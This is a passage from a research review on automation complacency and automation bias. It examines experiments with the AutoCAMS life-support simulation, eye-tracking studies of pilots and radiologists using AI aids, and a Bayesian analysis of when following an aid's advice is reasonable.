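A cleaner test would give everyone the same displays and randomly assign some people to be prompted to look at the oxygen screen at set intervals. If the prompted group caught more failures, and the gain matched the increase in looks after a failure began, reduced looking would be a cause of the misses. If they looked more but caught no more failures, the misses would arise after looking, in how people use what they see.

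### Trust and gaze

In the 2010 model, a run of correct performance makes a person trust the automation more and monitor it less. Researchers have looked for this pattern by measuring how trust and gaze change together. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people track a target by hand while monitoring a system with a 70%-reliable signaling aid. Over three sessions, participants looked at the monitoring task less. Their trust based on the aid's performance rose, but their trust in how it worked and in the purpose behind it did not.

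This result fits the positive feedback loop better than the AutoCAMS experiments did, where students kept opening nearly all the readings they needed. But people also get better at a task over three sessions, so they might need fewer looks to learn the same amount. Their trust could rise over the same period without causing them to look less. Sato and colleagues see the result as a sign that repeated experience can help people match their trust to what the aid can do.

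How often people look can also affect how much they trust the automation. In the near-perfect automation study, trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. Someone who rarely looks will miss more failures and so have less reason to lose trust. Trust measured at the end of such a session would therefore tend to be highest among the people who had looked least, even if trust had no effect on where anyone looked.

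Results on scan patterns are less consistent. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment with a similar monitoring task. People with higher performance-based trust moved their eyes more randomly between areas. In the near-perfect automation study, though, the people who caught the false alarm had more complex scans. If both results are right, irregular scanning can accompany both trusting an aid and catching its mistakes. It may reflect relaxed monitoring in a quiet period and active searching when something has gone wrong, so gaze entropy is a poor index of complacency unless the researcher knows what was happening at the time.

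Part of the difficulty is that researchers have to infer trust. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the available measures into questionnaires, behavior and physiological recordings, and warn that many capture only one facet of trust. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used gaze as one measure of trust in 24 US Army aviators, who flew four sessions of a multitasking simulation. The aviators spent less time watching a task the automation was doing when they could choose whether to hand it over than when the system took it over.

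Vogl and colleagues count this fall in looking as an improvement, because the aviators had been over-monitoring the automated task. In a study of complacency, it could count as a fault. If trust is defined partly by short dwell times, the finding that trusting people look less follows from the definition. To test whether trust explains how much people look, researchers need to measure it beforehand and without using gaze.

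### Learning not to respond

People might also miss failures because they have lost the habit of acting on what they see. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that researchers knew when complacency occurs but lacked a strong psychological theory of it. Their network model reproduces the known pattern of complacency through learning.

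A network of this kind can model an operator who becomes complacent without looking away. Some of its units can represent what the operator perceives and others what the operator does, and connections strengthen with use. While the automation handles every fault, the operator sees abnormal readings and does nothing, so the connection from abnormal readings to inaction grows stronger. When the automation fails, the operator still sees the abnormal reading as clearly as before, but inaction has become the usual response. If the operator then has to correct faults by hand for a while, the connection from readings to action recovers.

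Withdrawn attention can explain the same recovery. Operators who have to correct faults by hand expect to find them on the display, so they look at it more, and they may keep expecting faults after the automation resumes. Automation with variable reliability could have a similar effect, because operators regularly see it miss problems. Detection rates alone are therefore not enough to tell which account is right.

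Gaze data could show whether people miss automation failures because they have withdrawn attention or because they have only learned not to respond. If they have withdrawn attention, they should look at the automated task less as the reliable period goes on, and most of those who miss the failure should not have looked at the task after the failure began. A period of manual control should then restore both looking and detection. If they have only learned not to respond, those who miss the failure should have looked at the task about as often as those who catch it, and a period of manual control should improve detection without much change in gaze.

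People who looked at the failure and did nothing may also not have registered what they saw, so the experimenter would need to ask them what the reading was, as Reichenbach and colleagues did with wrong diagnoses.

Looking is also an action, and a network could learn to stop looking when it never leads to anything useful. The operator's habit of checking the oxygen screen would then fade in the same way as the habit of correcting faults, and learning would explain why attention withdraws. An experimenter could separate the two habits by showing the failure where the operator is already looking. If operators who had worked with reliable automation still responded less often than those who had worked manually, a lost habit of looking could not be the reason.

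The existing gaze studies suggest that learned inaction is not the whole explanation. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers looked at the radar less with the aid, and Sato and colleagues' participants looked less from session to session. A model that changes only the response would not predict either decrease. The robotic arm study is more consistent with learned inaction, because its participants had more collisions and near misses than their predicted looking could account for.

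## What people check before they accept advice

When an aid diagnoses a specific fault, such as a faulty nitrogen valve, the operator can check the diagnosis by opening a few readings. Withdrawn attention could most simply cause a commission error by leading the operator to skip this check. Click logs from AutoCAMS show that some people follow wrong advice after an incomplete check, but many others follow it after opening every reading they needed. Eye tracking shows that an aid can also narrow radiologists' search of an image, but the narrower search sometimes goes with better performance.

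### How AutoCAMS records a check

The life-support system in AutoCAMS controls oxygen, nitrogen (for cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and runs by itself until something breaks. In the version Manzey and colleagues used, the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems can develop nine different faults, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a defective sensor.

A fault turns on a master alarm and starts a timer. The participant has to identify the cause and choose the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant keeps the affected subsystem stable by hand, unless the aid is advanced enough to do it.

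In AutoCAMS, the aid displays its diagnosis along with the alarm. The raw data for checking the diagnosis are tank levels, valve flows and graphs of each subsystem's recent history. These stay hidden until a person clicks on them, and each click shows one item for 10 seconds. The click log is therefore very good evidence of a skipped check, because nobody can see a reading without opening it. Eye tracking is less conclusive for a gauge in plain view, because a person may notice it in peripheral vision.

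Participants must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon as fast as they can when it appears, about twice a minute. These two jobs give them a reason to cut a check short.

In the experiment with three aids, students spent one 40-minute block diagnosing faults manually and then three blocks with an aid. The aid correctly diagnosed six faults in each of those three blocks, so it had been right 18 times in a row before its first wrong diagnosis, not counting practice.

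### A standard for adequate checking

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced a way to decide how much checking is enough. Researchers analyze each fault in advance and list the readings a person needs to confirm or reject the diagnosis unambiguously. They then calculate:

verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ readings necessary

The score counts only what a student opens between the alarm and the first repair order. If a diagnosis takes four readings to verify and the student opens three of them in that time, the score is 0.75. Opening ten irrelevant readings as well would not raise it.

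Researchers can calculate this score without knowing whether the student made an error, so they don't have to infer complacency from the error it is meant to explain.

A score of 1 is a demanding standard. Suppose a full check takes 10 seconds and a wrong repair adds 60 seconds of manual control. A student who cared only about time should check only if the aid was wrong more than one time in six. In the experiment with three aids, the aid was wrong less often than that, once in 19 diagnoses. But the experimenters had told the students to check every diagnosis, so the students knew that an incomplete check fell short. A wrong repair on a real spacecraft could also take far more than a minute to make up for, or do other serious harm.

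### When people cut a check short

Students in the experiment with three aids opened nearly all the necessary readings throughout, but they skipped more when a diagnosis was harder to check. The hardest faults took two readings and two interventions, in which the student operated the controls and observed the effect to tell two possible diagnoses apart.

| Difficulty of the check | Steps needed | Average verification score | Most checks that could have been incomplete |
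|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 readings | 97.6% | about 5% |
| Medium | 3 or 4 readings | 93.1% | about 28% |
| High | 2 readings and 2 interventions | 91.1% | about 36% |

The last column is calculated from the averages, assuming that each incomplete check lacked only one step. Missing one of the four steps lowers the score for that fault by 25 percentage points, so about 36% of checks would have to miss a step to lower the average by 8.9 points. If students instead skipped every step in the incomplete checks, only about 9% of the hardest checks would have been incomplete. The average can therefore be above 90% even if students skipped steps in many checks.

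On the hardest faults, most students whose aid also carried out the repair opened the necessary readings but skipped the interventions. Manzey and colleagues point out that these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and suggest that this habit carried over to their checks. Effort may also have mattered, since an intervention takes more work than a click. Either way, the students skipped checks selectively, which a general loss of attention would not predict.

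In the experiment with 88 students, the effect of an early failure may also be larger than it looks. In the long sessions, the average score was 97.4% for students with an early failure and 92.0% for those without. If every incomplete check lacked one of three readings, the students with an early failure left about 8% of their checks incomplete and the others about 24%.

Despite that gap, the two groups made similar numbers of commission errors in the long sessions. Two of the 22 students with an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 22 without one. Most of the benefit of an early failure came from the short sessions, where none of the students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis and six of those without one did. With groups this small, a real difference could have gone undetected in the long sessions, but they don't provide evidence that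 more complete checking prevented errors.

### Whether skipped checks predict errors

The best evidence that skipped checks lead to commission errors comes from Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 experiment, in which 24 people used an aid to diagnose faults in a process control simulation. Some of them experienced wrong diagnoses during training, which significantly increased their later checking, unlike the missed alarms that Bahner and colleagues used. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants (21%) followed it. These five had generally checked the aid's diagnoses less than the others had.

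But there were only five errors, so one or two people with unusual habits could have strongly affected the result. The researchers also concluded that complacency can lead to commission errors but doesn't always. For example, someone who opens only two of the four necessary readings may happen to open one that contradicts the aid.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same relation in their experiment with three aids. Verification scores did not differ significantly between the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis and the 24 who rejected it. Seven of the 18 had checked incompletely, but the other 11 had opened everything they needed.

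The seven incomplete checks do not show how much skipping raised the risk of error, because some of the 24 students who rejected the diagnosis may also have checked incompletely. If nine of them did, then seven of the 16 students with incomplete checks made the error (44%), as did 11 of the 26 with complete checks (42%), and checking made almost no difference. If only two did, the error rates were 78% and 33%, and checking made a large difference. The similar scores of the two groups suggest that the truth is closer to the first case.

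In the experiment with 88 students, six of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely. Across both experiments, incomplete checks preceded 13 of 29 commission errors (45%). Incomplete checking therefore doesn't explain the other 16.

Part of the reason may be that these students checked so much. When nearly everyone opens nearly every necessary reading, skipped readings can account for only a few errors, and the score can barely distinguish people who err from people who don't. Skipped readings could account for a much larger share of errors in a workplace where nobody insists on a check and a typical worker opens half the readings. The experiments are therefore better evidence that complete checks do not guarantee detection than that skipping is a minor cause of error in general.

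### Accountability and trust

If skipped checks cause commission errors, getting people to check more should reduce them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this by holding some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their performance. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy used a checking display more and made fewer errors. Because the experimenters decided who was accountable, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between carefulness and good results.

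But people who expect to justify a decision may do more than open the display to check. They may also think harder about what it shows, or give less weight to the aid because "the computer told me" sounds like a weak excuse. Accountability reduced errors in the experiment, but the results don't show how much of the reduction came from the extra checks.

Mosier and colleagues tried the same approach with professional pilots in a flight simulator, but imposing accountability on some of them had no significant effect. Another reminder may have added little because airline pilots already answer for their decisions at work. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. This correlation is hard to interpret because pilots who feel accountable may also be more skilled or conscientious.

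Trust may instead give people less reason to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged factual claims with advice from an AI system, and could also use the system's explanations and the underlying evidence. People who trusted the system more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425) and used the evidence less (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

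The 2010 model predicts this pattern, although trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's use of evidence. As with gaze, checking could also affect trust. Some participants said they trusted the system less when its conclusion contradicted the evidence, which they could discover only by reading the evidence.

### Searching an image with an aid

A radiologist's raw data are the image. Many aids mark areas that may contain disease but leave the whole image visible, so checking means examining the marked areas and searching the unmarked ones. Accepting a mark on healthy tissue is a commission error, and overlooking a cancer because the aid did not mark it is an omission error. An aid that leads radiologists to search less of the unmarked area should therefore cause mainly omission errors. Commission errors are more likely to depend on how carefully radiologists examine the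 marks.

In two experiments by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), 47 people without medical training searched for a target in visual noise, some of them with an aid that marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors. In both experiments, people with the aid examined less of the image. In one, they also missed more of the unmarked targets than people without the aid did. In the other, where the marks gave information about what an object was, misses did not increase significantly.

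In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found that 12 radiologists searched less of the breast when they read mammograms with AI. The radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI, and half of the women had breast cancer. With AI, the area around the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, and they looked at the lesion region for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time did not change significantly.

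The radiologists also became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. The area under the curve, an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers and colleagues therefore describe the search as more efficient. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they also thought AI's ability to direct radiologists' gaze could raise concerns about automation bias. Both judgments may be right, since a narrow search saves effort when the AI marks a cancer but could miss one it doesn't mark. Averages over all the mammograms mostly reflect the AI's usual performance and reveal little about cases where it was wrong.

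In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue as suspicious in another 14.

When the AI missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of these cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also fixated, or paused, slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, which is less than one fewer fixation in a 25-second reading. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole 32 percentage point drop, unless the missing fixations would mostly have landed on the cancer. The fixation rate can't settle this because it doesn't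 record where readers looked.

Surprisingly, readers' specificity, the share of these healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with the AI's false marks, while their average fixation shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. One possible reason is that the AI gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about tissue that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy breast that six of the ten readers wrongly called suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, which added three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%.

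In this study, less looking accompanied more omission errors but fewer of the errors that a false mark might be expected to cause. Whether performance got worse therefore depended on what the AI's output led readers to believe about the part of the image they were examining, and a change in gaze alone did not predict it.

The readers always worked without AI first, so they could have looked less the second time because the task was familiar. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which makes familiarity a less likely explanation. But this result is also puzzling, because readers don't know in advance when the AI is wrong. If an absence of marks reduces their search, it should do so both in healthy breasts and in those with a cancer the AI missed. Only six of the cases were healthy breasts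 that the AI had correctly cleared, too few for a good comparison.

An aid can also widen the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for nodules in 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI system. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. But they always read the images with boxes first, so they may have searched less in the second session because they were more practiced or less interested.

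The three radiologists differed greatly. One typically spent 5.2 seconds on an image with a correct box and covered 53% of the lungs, while the others spent 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. The fast reader accepted eight of the 12 boxes that falsely marked a healthy image, while the others accepted one each. On 12 images that had a nodule but no box from the aid, the fast reader answered two correctly with the aid and eight without it. The other two each did slightly better with the aid.

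This fits the idea that people who search less are more vulnerable to both errors. But the boxes did not cause the fast reader's limited search, because this reader also covered the least of the lungs without boxes and covered slightly more with them. A quick reading style may lead a person both to search less and to accept an aid's output more readily. Three people are too few to support a conclusion about radiologists in general, but the pattern is a reason to run a larger study.

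Researchers can also have people examine the image before they see the advice, which avoids having to determine where they look afterward. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues that did this. When radiologists saw the AI's output first, they followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they made their own assessment first, they still revised it toward the AI's wrong answer in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). They had already examined the image in those 61 cases, so skipping that step cannot explain the revisions, although they may have changed their minds without looking again.

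## Looking at the data without taking it in

Skipped checks cannot explain 16 of the 29 commission errors in the AutoCAMS experiments, because the students who made them had opened every reading they needed. But attention could also lapse during a check. An operator might click on the valve flow out of habit, see the number, and move on without working out what it implies for the diagnosis. Some evidence suggests that this happens, but it comes from very few people, and most of it has other possible explanations.

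### Putting the display where people already look

The idea is older than the AutoCAMS experiments and came from research on monitoring. In 1997 Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman superimposed the display of an automated task on a tracking task that people did by hand, so the automated display was in front of them the whole time. If people become complacent only because they look away from the automated task, this arrangement should have prevented complacency, but Duley and colleagues still found it.

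This result suggests that making a display easy to look at is not enough, but it doesn't show why. People following a moving target may never look directly at a gauge a few degrees away. Or they may see the abnormal reading but have lost the habit of responding to it, as with the learned inaction in Farrell and Lewandowsky's network model.

### How long people spent on contradictory readings

In two experiments from 2008 that Manzey and colleagues review, only a minority of the people who had fully checked wrong advice followed it. This pattern did not recur in the experiment with three aids, where 11 of the 18 students who erred had checked completely. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, published before the full report of that experiment, describes its result as an even split.

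Manzey and colleagues then compared how long students spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, students who would later accept its wrong one spent about as long per reading as students who would reject it. When the wrong diagnosis came, the students who rejected it spent much longer on each reading, while those who accepted it spent about as long as before.

Someone who notices that a flow reading contradicts the diagnosis would be expected to stop and think about it. The students who erred did not slow down, so Manzey and colleagues inferred that they had not noticed the contradiction and that discounting was an unlikely explanation. They compared the error to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman describe the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris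 (1999). Viewers followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a "gorilla" walking through the scene.

The timing evidence is weaker than it first appears. Students who rejected the diagnosis had to work out the right one before they could order a repair, and they may have spent some of their extra time on that. The unchanged pace of the students who erred is more informative, but an operator could discount a reading in about a second by thinking "the aid is always right, so this gauge must be off," and that second would be hard to detect in an average over several readings. The average also covered all 18 students who erred, including the seven who had skipped part of the check.

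The two groups also worked at the same pace beforehand, which the attentional account does not easily explain. If some students had already withdrawn their attention, one might expect them to have hurried through the readings. Perhaps all the students were checking absentmindedly, and the contradictory reading happened to catch the attention of only some. Or perhaps pace is a poor measure of attention when every reading is what the person expects. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the data were inconclusive, and designed their experiment with 88 students partly to settle the matter.

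### What people could report afterwards

After the final, wrong diagnosis in that experiment, the experimenters asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings compared with one another. The last question matters because a person can tell some faults apart only by comparing two readings.

Reichenbach and colleagues used the students' answers and the click log to sort the errors. If a student had not opened all the necessary readings, the researchers attributed the error to an incomplete check. If the student had opened them all but could not report what the readings showed, they counted the check as complete but "without awareness". If the student could report the contradiction, they counted the error as discounting.

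Four of the five students who accepted the wrong diagnosis after a complete check could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared, although he had opened both. The fifth knew about all the contradictory readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

A standard nitrogen flow was a sign of the fault that the aid had wrongly named. The three students therefore reported what they would have seen if the aid had been right. This is close to Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias as using an automated cue in place of processing information. It is unclear whether the students took the flow to be standard while looking at it or filled in the answer when the experimenter asked.

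### Sorting the 29 errors

The table gives pooled results from the two experiments and shows how each kind of error bears on the claim that complacency and automation bias share an attentional mechanism.

| What happened before the error | Three aids | 88 students | Total | Bearing on a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | 7 | 6 | 13 | Supports it, because the person did not seek out all the evidence |
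| Complete check, faulty report of the readings | Not asked | 4 | 4 | Supports it if the person was inattentive during the check |
| Complete check, no questions about the readings | 11 | 0 | 11 | Unclear, because the only evidence is the students' average pace |
| Complete check, correct report of the contradiction | Not asked | 1 | 1 | Counts against it |

Incomplete checks alone account for 45% of the errors. Adding the four students with faulty reports brings the share to 59%, and also adding the 11 students whom nobody questioned brings it to 97%. Attention could therefore explain fewer than half of the errors or nearly all of them, depending on how we interpret what these 15 students did after opening the right readings.

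If the 11 students resembled the five who answered questions, four of whom gave faulty reports, about nine of the 11 would have done so too, and inattention would explain about 26 of the 29 errors. This estimate of the missing part is very uncertain because it relies on only five students. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share with faulty reports runs from 28% to 99%, and at the lower end only about three of the 11 would have been inattentive. The experiments also used different aids, and the students worked with them for different lengths of time. Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid fail, which may have changed how they checked.

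Manzey and colleagues conclude that withdrawn attention could explain the "vast majority" of the errors in the experiment with 88 students. It could explain ten of the 11 errors if the faulty reports reflect inattention. The evidence is a click log for six of the ten, showing that the student never opened a necessary reading, and a questionnaire for the other four.

### Eyes on the display and no action

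If the two errors share a mechanism that includes looking without seeing, people should sometimes look at evidence of a problem the automation has not reported and still miss the problem. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded something like this in airline pilots. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), an early account of the study, describes ten captains and ten first officers who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

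Mumaw and Billman describe one event in which the experimenters put the autopilot in a mode that would not start the airplane's descent at the planned point. A display in front of the pilots showed the mode. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display while it showed the wrong mode and did nothing about it.

In this event, as in the pooled AutoCAMS experiments, slightly more than half of those who erred had looked at the information they needed. But the pilots may have erred for a different reason. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the airplane had stayed level. A pilot who did not know what the mode does could read it with full attention and still expect the airplane to descend. The researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation after the flight for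 this reason, and Mumaw and Billman leave open whether the nine were unaware of the mode or misunderstood it.

The AutoCAMS students had passed a test on diagnosing the faults, so their errors are better evidence of inattention than the pilots' errors are.

*Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, a NASA simulator study by Dill and Young, has similar problems. It examined approaches by ten airline crews in which another aircraft sometimes moved into their path. In 13 flights, the pilots either never mentioned the intruder or mentioned it only after seeing it on the runway. At least one pilot was looking at the navigation display, which showed the intruder, for about 27% of the conflict. The average look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds, which Dill and Young consider long enough to detect a conflict.

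Dill and Young suspect inattentional blindness, but they also suggest that the crews may have been concentrating on another part of the display, may not have had enough training to interpret it, or may have thought the intruder was a normal part of the simulation. Dill and Young judged awareness by what the crews said, so a crew that noticed the intruder and silently dismissed it would count as blind to it. The type of conflict also mattered, as crews commented on the intruder in nine of ten flights in one scenario but in only one of seven in another. Paying less attention to the display as a whole would not produce such a large difference unless some conflicts were much easier to see.

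Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a person can look at something without attending to it. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about a vacation or working out what a radio message means. They also cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022, in which the crew visually checked the flaps before takeoff but did not notice that the setting was wrong. No automated advice misled the crew, so people can evidently look at information without taking it in even when they have no aid to rely on.

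Mind-wandering explains a missed leak more naturally than it explains a wrong repair. Mumaw and Billman cite a study by Casner and Schooler (2015) in which pilots seemed able to hold off mind-wandering when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. An alarm begins such a period, so an operator whose mind wanders through a quiet hour may still be fully alert when checking a diagnosis. If that operator then fails to take in the flow reading, mind-wandering is probably not the reason.

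In the AutoCAMS experiment, Manzey and colleagues recorded clicks and questionnaire answers but did not track the students' eyes. A click shows that a reading was on the screen for 10 seconds, but the student could have spent that time looking at the carbon dioxide level for the other task. Some students who seemed to look at a reading without taking it in may therefore have opened it but never looked at it, which would be a failure of overt attention. Repeating the experiment with an eye tracker would distinguish these cases from real failures to take in the reading.

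### What a faulty report reveals

The strongest evidence that the four students were inattentive comes from comparing them with the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Four of the five students who accepted the diagnosis after a complete check could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with only four of the 77 (5%) who rejected it. Even with so few people, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

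However, noticing a contradiction makes a reading easier to remember. A student who rejected the diagnosis because the nitrogen flow was low had a good reason to remember the flow a few seconds later. A student who read the number attentively but didn't connect it with the diagnosis might have forgotten it by the time the question came. Mumaw and Billman warn that questions asked after the event test memory as well as awareness. The experimenters asked immediately, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

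A fairer comparison would be with students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis after a complete check, since they would have had no contradiction to help them remember. The experimenter would need to ask about something the diagnosis did not reveal, such as the exact level of a tank, so that the students could not infer the answer without reading the gauge. If these students also did badly, superficial checking would be common, and the students who erred would be those who happened to be doing it when the aid failed. That would fit well with the 2010 model, in which inattention is common but causes errors only when the automation is wrong. If the students did well, the four with faulty reports would look more unusual.

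In the 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Inattention to those cues cannot explain the false memories, because the cues did not exist. The pilots must have supplied them from their expectations, either during the event or when they described it.

This finding makes it more believable that an aid's message can lead people to think they have seen confirming evidence. It also makes a faulty AutoCAMS report a less reliable sign of inattention, because a student who had registered the low flow might later have remembered it as standard to fit the decision.

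Students might also have justified their decision deliberately. The experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis, so a student who reported a low flow would be admitting to having ignored it, as one student did. The unchanged pace in the earlier experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because people who knowingly overruled a reading would probably have hesitated, on average. But the earlier experiment involved different students, and the experimenters did not ask them what they had seen.

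Ordinary misreading probably explains only a few of the errors. In the experiment with three aids, 14 students worked without an aid, and one of them misdiagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong for the others. Students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of faults across the three blocks in which the other groups had one. At those rates, three or four of the 42 students with an aid would have misdiagnosed that fault anyway, but 18 did. To explain the errors, misreading would also have had to lead students to the same wrong diagnosis as the aid.

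Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or interpret evidence in a way that supports what one already believes, is harder to rule out. Manzey and colleagues consider it unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. That is a good argument against the idea that students thought about the readings and still misinterpreted them, since a trained person would not conclude that a very low flow was standard. It is less convincing if the bias acts on a quick glance, because a student who opens the flow meter expecting a standard flow may think the number matches without reading it properly.

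In that case the student is paying attention, but the aid's diagnosis determines what they expect to find. This differs from withdrawn attention, which Manzey and colleagues describe as investing less effort in the check. Still, what the automation leads people to expect could link the two errors. An operator who glances at the oxygen pressure while the alarm is silent expects it to be normal, and may miss a low reading in the same way. If so, people could make both errors while checking as often as the rules require.

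### Keeping the theory open to refutation

If every error after a complete check counts as inattention, no commission error can count against the theory. Manzey and colleagues' account of the experiment with three aids comes close to this problem, because they proposed a less visible form of withdrawn attention after the students, contrary to expectation, did not skip checks.

The experiment with 88 students could have produced evidence against that proposal. If all five students with complete checks had reported the contradiction correctly, the result would have favored discounting under the experiment's rule for sorting errors. But the rule can overcount inattention because it treats every faulty report as inattention, even though forgetting, justification and confirmation bias can also produce one. It counts an error as discounting only if the student remembers the contradiction and is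 willing to report it. One in five is therefore better read as a minimum for discounting in this small group than as an estimate of how common it was.

A better test would measure attention before the aid fails. The experimenter could interrupt students while the aid's diagnoses are still correct and ask about readings they had just opened. If inattention causes the later errors, students who answer poorly should be more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Mumaw and Billman point out that such questions can lead people to monitor for the sake of the test, so each student should get only one or two, without warning.

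Experimenters could also make students take in the reading. AutoCAMS already requires them to enter the carbon dioxide level every minute, and it could require them to enter the nitrogen flow before accepting a diagnosis. Copying a number takes little thought, so they should also have to mark the flow as low, standard or high. If students missed the contradiction because they didn't take in the reading, far fewer should now accept the wrong diagnosis.

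## Seeing contrary evidence and still following the advice

Making people mark the nitrogen flow as low before they accept a diagnosis would not prevent every commission error, because some would mark it correctly and still accept the wrong diagnosis, like the one AutoCAMS student who knew about the contradictory readings. Inattention cannot explain that kind of error. It is not always a mistake in reasoning either, because it can be reasonable to give a reliable aid more weight than an uncertain reading.

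### When following the advice is correct

Bayes' rule gives the weight that each source deserves. Suppose either the nitrogen valve (N) or the oxygen valve (O) is faulty. The odds that it is N, given the aid's advice and one reading, are

odds of N = prior odds of N × P(advice | N)/P(advice | O) × P(reading | N)/P(reading | O)

Each ratio measures how much more likely a piece of information is if the nitrogen valve is faulty than if the oxygen valve is. This form of the rule assumes that the aid and the reading err independently.

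If the two faults are equally likely at the start, the prior odds are 1. An aid that is right 95% of the time names the nitrogen valve, which multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reading is ten times as likely with an oxygen fault, which multiplies them by 1/10. The odds still favor the nitrogen valve by 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. In 100 such conflicts, an operator who always followed the aid would repair the wrong valve about 34 times, and one who always followed the reading would do so about 66 times. An experimenter would score all 34 as commission errors, although the operator had no better policy without more information.

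Students in the AutoCAMS experiment with three aids could have inferred the 95% figure from their aid's 18 correct diagnoses. For an aid with that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate, gives a reliability of 19/20.

The students could also open more than one reading. If a second independent reading also favors the oxygen fault by 10 to 1, the odds of a nitrogen fault fall to 19 to 100, or about 16%. An operator who follows the aid after only the first reading has weighed that reading correctly but stopped checking too soon, which is a failure of verification.

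This defense fails when the readings are unequivocal. If they are 10,000 times as likely with an oxygen fault as with the fault the aid diagnosed, the probability that the aid is right is about 0.2%. To justify following it, an operator would need to believe it was more than 99.99% reliable, and 18 correct diagnoses cannot support that belief. A well-trained student who took in such readings and still accepted the diagnosis gave them too little weight.

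The assumption of independence also matters, because an aid often works from the same readings the operator sees. If the aid has already taken an ambiguous reading into account, the operator shouldn't give that reading full weight as evidence against the aid's diagnosis. But if a reading rules out the diagnosis, the aid has made a mistake, and using the same data doesn't make its answer more credible.

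Bayes' rule also shows why an operator's choice alone cannot prove that the operator discounted the contrary evidence. Suppose the readings favor an oxygen fault by 1,000 to 1, but the operator follows a 95% reliable aid that diagnoses a different fault. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the aid's advice is worth 1.28 and the readings are worth 3. The operator may have counted the readings at less than 43% of their value, or may have thought the aid was more than 99.9% reliable. Either would lead to the same repair, so the experimenter has to ask how reliable the operator thinks each source is.

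Overrating the aid probably doesn't explain why students in Skitka's flight study followed its wrong instructions. After the flights, they estimated on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also knew that the gauges and map were always accurate, so when they followed a wrong instruction, they must have either failed to take in what the gauges and map showed or disregarded it.

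### Laying both sources before people

Skitka's scenario studies removed the need to search for evidence, to try to isolate how people weigh it. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airplane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students had to show that they understood what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied across these choices, as did whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

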